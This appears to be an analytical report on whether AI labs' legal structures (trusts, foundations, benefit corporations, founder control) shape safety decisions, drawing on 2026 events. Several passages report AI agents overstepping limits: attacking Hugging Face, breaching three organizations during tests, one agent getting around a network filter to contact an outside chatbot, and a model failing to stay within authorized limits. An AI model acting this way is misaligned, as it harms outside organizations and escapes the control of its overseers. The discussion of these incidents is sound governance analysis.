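Directors who fear a takeover may drop the tests themselves before anyone bids, which raises the share price and leaves a bidder nothing to gain. There is no similar pressure on a careless lab to become careful, because a buyer who wanted that change would have to pay at least $150 a share for a company that would then be worth $100.

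Hart and Zingales acknowledge that American law has weakened this threat. Delaware makes it hard for a bidder to pay the last stockholders much less than the first, and a common defence called a poison pill in effect forces the bidder to win a vote. They think the drift continues anyway, because many directors believe they have a duty to maximize the share price. They also doubt that benefit corporations would solve the problem, since courts rarely overrule a board's judgement.

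### Pressure from people already inside

A veto over takeovers does not limit the influence of employees and business partners. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected themselves against the wrong people. Both companies limited the power of ordinary stockholders but gave staff and large technology firms big stakes in future profits. The chapter calls these groups "superstakeholders" and predicts that they will push both labs towards profit.

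In the example above, an engineer with 10,000 shares would be $500,000 richer if the lab stopped testing. If the lab can't easily replace her, she can press for this without a vote. The sums at Anthropic are much larger. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) puts the combined equity of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at an estimated $232 billion. That averages about $44 million each, or less if the total includes the founders' stakes.

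Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, was the first to apply the idea of amoral drift to AI companies. Soon after OpenAI's board crisis, he wrote that another company can get around a lab's rules by hiring its staff, as Microsoft had offered to do. According to Matteo Gatti's review of the article in Jotwell, Tallarita also argues that even if lawyers could write a contract that fully stopped a lab from pursuing profit, investors would prefer to fund competitors with vaguer rules.

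Tallarita (2024) also doubts that anyone could write such a contract. It could forbid particular deals, such as selling technology to a for-profit company, but it could not specify whom to hire as chief executive or when to dismiss them. The board has to keep those decisions, so the mission depends on the directors' character, which outsiders can hardly judge. Tallarita therefore argues that protecting the board from investors isn't enough, because someone still has to hold the board to its mission.

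Tallarita's last argument is specific to AI. Contracts always leave gaps, and company law fills them by letting whoever controls an asset decide what happens to it. But while a board can normally close a dangerous factory, it may not be able to shut down an AI system that no longer obeys its owner. He concluded that governments would eventually need controls like those on nuclear materials.

These are good reasons not to rely on a lab's structure alone, but structure could still have an effect. A board that cannot stop every dangerous release might delay some of them. Finding out whether boards with unusual owners behave differently requires data.

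### What happens when a foundation owns a company

Denmark offers the best evidence because many of its companies belong to industrial foundations, which are nonprofits whose main purpose is to own and preserve a business. *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 foundation-owned companies with about 50,000 others between 2003 and 2012.

The foundations were steadier owners, and their companies borrowed less. Foundation-owned companies financed about 11 percentage points more of their assets with the owners' money, after adjustment for size, industry and profitability. Their managers also left less often, but this difference largely disappeared after a loss-making year, when the foundations seem to have replaced managers quickly. That is reassuring, because critics worry that foundation ownership protects bad managers.

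Foundation-owned companies had an estimated 30% chance of lasting more than 40 years, compared with 10% for the others. The researchers say part of this gap exists because founders usually give a foundation a company that has already succeeded. Foundation-owned companies were also much larger, averaging 817 employees against 38. When the researchers compared them only with family-owned companies, the difference in borrowing shrank to about 6 points, and there was no clear difference in how often companies closed or sold out.

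A broader index of long-term behaviour, covering investment, employment and financing, averaged 0.48 for foundation-owned companies and 0.46 for the rest. The difference is statistically significant but small.

Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) disclosed in *Corrigendum* that nine industrial foundations, including the one that owns the drug company Novo Nordisk, had helped pay for the project behind the study. The researchers used an official register and company accounts, which sponsors could not easily influence, but independent researchers should still check the results.

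A newer study comes closer to measuring social conduct. Thomsen reports in *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* that he and David Schröder examined companies in 28 countries and found that those owned by foundations scored 7.7 to 8.3 percentage points higher on environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings. He warns that the model depends heavily on the people who run the foundation, since no investors hold them to account. ESG ratings are also weak evidence of whether a company would withhold its best product because it might be dangerous.

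These findings may apply only partly to AI labs. A Danish foundation usually wants its company to survive, and borrowing less helps with that. OpenAI's and Anthropic's missions could instead require putting the company at risk, for example by halting the release of a model on which most of its revenue depends. A foundation that valued the company's survival above everything else might release the model.

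The other difference is capital. Foundation-owned companies tend to grow on their own earnings, and Thomsen and colleagues note that outside money may cost them more because the foundations don't want to dilute their ownership. Anthropic has contractual commitments of almost $900 billion, which it could not have made if it had relied on its own earnings. The Danish evidence comes mainly from companies whose owners could wait for returns.

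### What happens when a company becomes a benefit corporation

The evidence on benefit corporations is more about raising money than about safety decisions. *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy* (Chen and Mezzanotti, 2026) identified more than 6,000 public benefit corporations (PBCs) registered in Delaware by the end of 2024. Among new startups, 11.2% of PBCs raised venture capital within three years, compared with 5.6% of Delaware startups overall. The gap remained after adjusting for industry, location and founding year.

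Investors' own values seem to explain part of this. Venture firms invested more in public benefit corporations (PBCs) when they launched funds with social aims, and less in local PBCs when states restricted public pension funds from considering such aims. Backing PBCs did not seem to leave investors worse off, because venture-backed PBCs did at least as well as similar companies when their investors sold their stakes.

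So a lab can attract investors while keeping its formal mission. But investors may tolerate PBC status because it requires them to give up so little. Chen and Mezzanotti note that nothing guarantees a PBC will operate differently from an ordinary company. Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon, in *The Future or Fancy?*, similarly suggest that the status may be a secondary factor in venture investors' decisions. *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* argues that the standard legal rules weaken the commitment that the form is supposed to create.

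None of these studies measured whether PBCs made safer products. There are few listed PBCs to examine, and those that listed before Anthropic, including the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, were all small by comparison.

### Anthropic's two decisions in February 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company wants in place as its models become more capable. It had included a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. A new version took effect on 24 February. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

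Suppose tests show that the safeguards for Anthropic's next model won't be ready for three months, and a competitor is one month behind. The old pledge called for a pause in this situation, but the new policy lets Anthropic continue. The argument for the change is that a careful lab that stops alone only lets less careful ones overtake it. But the change removed the pledge for close races, where it would have mattered most because labs are most tempted to skip safety work.

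The trust had the standing to object. An earlier version of the policy, from 2024, required the board to approve changes after consulting the trust, and in February 2026 the trust gained the right to elect a fourth director. There is no public record of the trustees objecting. They may have agreed with the reasoning, or they may have decided that objecting wasn't worth a fight with the founders.

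The other decision was to refuse the US Defense Department's terms. Anthropic already sold Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies through Palantir, a defence contractor. NPR reports that negotiations broke down in February after Anthropic kept its limits on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Because Anthropic refused, it lost the military's business and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk.

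Anthropic's direct loss was probably modest, since its 2025 Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, about 1% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The supply-chain label was more dangerous because it could have driven away companies that do business with the military. Anthropic's managers could have avoided that risk by signing, but they accepted it.

Sarah Kreps of Cornell questioned how far Anthropic's refusal reflects its mission, given its work with Palantir, whose software the military uses for targeting. Anthropic refused two uses and accepted many others, though it gave something up by refusing those two. OpenAI, which a nonprofit controls, and Google, an ordinary company, both signed with the Pentagon.

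The trust, the founders and the benefit status were all in place for both decisions, so they can't by themselves explain why Anthropic kept an expensive restriction on the military and dropped one on itself. Both decisions would be explained if its leaders believed that limits on military use were worth defending even if no other company did, but that a pause by one company wasn't worthwhile.

### The pauses and delays from July to September

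The summer's pauses followed accidents. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from trial and reward. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that this pause lasted two weeks and that its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organizations during badly configured tests. The company said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

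OpenAI had to pause work again in September. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in training got around a network filter on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. In response, OpenAI suspended training and testing of its most capable models, along with any other work in which they used tools.

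Days later, news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

Meta had also delayed a version of its Muse model over safety and security concerns. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, mentioned the delay in mid-September while implying that the industry did not need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Google is not publicly known to have paused training for safety that summer, but it restricted early access to Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September.

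The table sets out who seems to have made each decision:

| Decision in 2026 | Who decided, as far as is known | Main cost | Known part of a nonprofit or trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pause pledge | Management and the board | None at once | The trust was due to be consulted |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms | Management | Military sales and a damaging label | None |
| OpenAI pauses training in August and September | Management | Weeks of work on new models | The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) reportedly received briefings |
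| Anthropic pauses tests and some training | Management | Several weeks of some work | None |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Management | Sales of the new model | None, though the SSC could have ordered it |
| Meta delays Muse | Management | A later launch | Meta has no such body |
| Google limits access to Gemini 4 Argon | Management | Some early sales | Google has no such body |

OpenAI's rules also leave most safety decisions to managers. An internal group assesses a model's risks, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release, as Stokel-Walker explains. The SSC can then overrule a release. It has asked for delays before, so managers may have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because they expected the committee to object. A veto can change decisions without anyone using it, so its effect is very hard to observe.

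Meta is an ordinary corporation in which Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, yet it held back a model over safety concerns, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. Of the three cases, this is the hardest to reconcile with the view that legal form matters most. But we don't know how long Meta's delay lasted or how serious the problem was, so Meta may have given up much less than the other two companies did.

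### What else could explain these decisions?

Fear of lawsuits could explain much of what OpenAI did. Whoever owns it, a company whose agents have just attacked another business has good reason to stop the tests, because a second attack would be far harder to defend in court. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all had models break into other organizations' systems, and all three slowed some of their work. But fear of lawsuits doesn't explain Anthropic's refusal to sign with the Pentagon, which created legal and political trouble for the company.

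State attorneys general pressed OpenAI to be more careful after July, while the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to impose fewer restrictions. The White House generally opposed limits on AI development, so federal officials probably had little to do with the summer's pauses. The labs may have hoped, though, that slowing down voluntarily would prevent stricter laws.

Competition explains some of the decisions better than others. Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos model in April because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. In June, the company released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards. Stavros Gadinis of Berkeley told NPR that agreement between the trust and the founders had helped Anthropic hold Mythos back, but that Anthropic believed it was ahead of its competitors at the time. His account supports the theory that labs delay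 releases when they see little risk of losing ground to competitors. No public record shows what the trust itself did about Mythos.

The same theory is a weaker explanation for OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI made that decision within days of Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 5.5, a strong new model, and just before Google announced Gemini 4 Argon. A lab that cared only about keeping up with competitors would have looked for a way to release it. However, OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra, so its customers still had a model to use.

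Anthropic's plans also depend on what competitors do. Mowshowitz interprets its prospectus to mean that the company will not slow down alone. Anthropic has committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, but it thinks other steps to pace AI development would have to apply across the industry.

The evidence that staff pressure changes safety decisions is mixed. Hundreds of Google employees asked the company to reconsider its Pentagon contract, but it kept the contract. Employees at Anthropic often joined because of safety, and its managers would have risked losing some of them by accepting the Pentagon's terms, but nobody has shown that this risk changed the decision. Staff can also push the other way, as OpenAI's did in 2023, and this is more likely when they have more money at stake.

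Its leaders' beliefs are perhaps the best single explanation for Anthropic's choices in February, but this explanation is almost too flexible. Dario Amodei can believe that safety is very important and still conclude that a particular pause would achieve nothing. Outsiders infer his beliefs mostly from his decisions, so they can't easily use those beliefs to predict the next one.

A comparison of four companies can't show which of these explanations is right, because there are more possible causes than companies and the causes occur together. Anthropic's founders worry about AI, for example, and they also chose to give the company a trust. If Anthropic is more careful than Meta, the trust may be the reason, or the founders may have been equally careful without one. The companies also faced different accidents, customers and competitors.

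The record of 2026 offers some evidence that labs will accept expensive delays, but very little that their legal structures caused those delays. A fair test would compare how the same managers handled the same dangerous model with and without a trust above them. The closest real evidence would be a public disagreement in which a trust or nonprofit wanted to delay a release, managers wanted to go ahead, and one side won. No such case is known from 2026.

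### Does founder control protect a mission?

Amoral drift is an argument for leaving founders in charge. A small stockholder sells to a careless bidder because her shares won't decide the outcome. Founders who hold most of the votes can't use that excuse, because they know their votes will decide it. Hart and Zingales list shares with extra votes among the ways a founder can protect a company's purpose after selling most of the stock, but they note that such companies have their own governance problems.

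Anthropic's refusal in February fits this argument. Its leaders could defy a powerful customer without worrying that a hostile majority of stockholders would replace them. An ordinary board might have made the same choice, but it would have had to defend that choice to stockholders at the next board election.

The opposite view is that founder control only moves unchecked power from investors to a few insiders. It protects whatever the founders want, and they may change their minds. For example, xAI dropped its benefit corporation status under Elon Musk. Zuckerberg's control of Meta let him delay a model, but it would also let him release one against his staff's advice.

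Anthropic's trust is supposed to limit this risk, but the founders also have some influence over its choice of directors. According to an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News, appointing or removing one of the trust's four directors requires the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control. If they do, the trust could replace only three directors without their cooperation.

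The founders can also end the trust, but NPR reports that this takes the approval of all seven of them and a majority of the voting stockholders. Any one founder could therefore block it, which protects the trust better than requiring only a majority of founders would. Tallarita still sees a danger that founders and employees would unite against the trustees in a dispute over safety. Each founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion, so all of them would have a large financial interest in the outcome.

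Some critics object to the trust and the nonprofit as well as to the founders. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School compare OpenAI and Anthropic with Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker that kept a separate board for its social mission after Unilever bought it. *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (Governance Intelligence, 2026) reports their warning that such guardians, whom investors did not elect, can override investors' interests in the name of a mission. According to Fortune (2026), only three companies have ever given mission guardians this much power, and one of those experiments "ended in spectacular failure".

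Ben & Jerry's is an odd example of guardians with too much power, though. The company accused Unilever of dismissing Ben & Jerry's chief executive for supporting the brand's political activism, which suggests that its board could not protect even its own management. Investors in OpenAI and Anthropic also knew about the unusual voting rights when they bought their shares. People who might be harmed by a dangerous model never agreed to any terms, so the lack of any check on their behalf seems the more serious problem.

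Tallarita would give outsiders both the power and a financial reason to enforce a lab's mission, but he admits that nobody has worked out how and that the problem may have no solution. In the meantime, he wants labs to publish as much about their ownership, pay and major contracts as listed companies do. Anthropic's listing has brought it closer to that standard. Gadinis expects investors' questions to draw out more information about safety too, and thinks this could influence the company as much as its formal structure does. But investors will also ask how much money each delay costs them, and Anthropic's managers now have to answer that every quarter.
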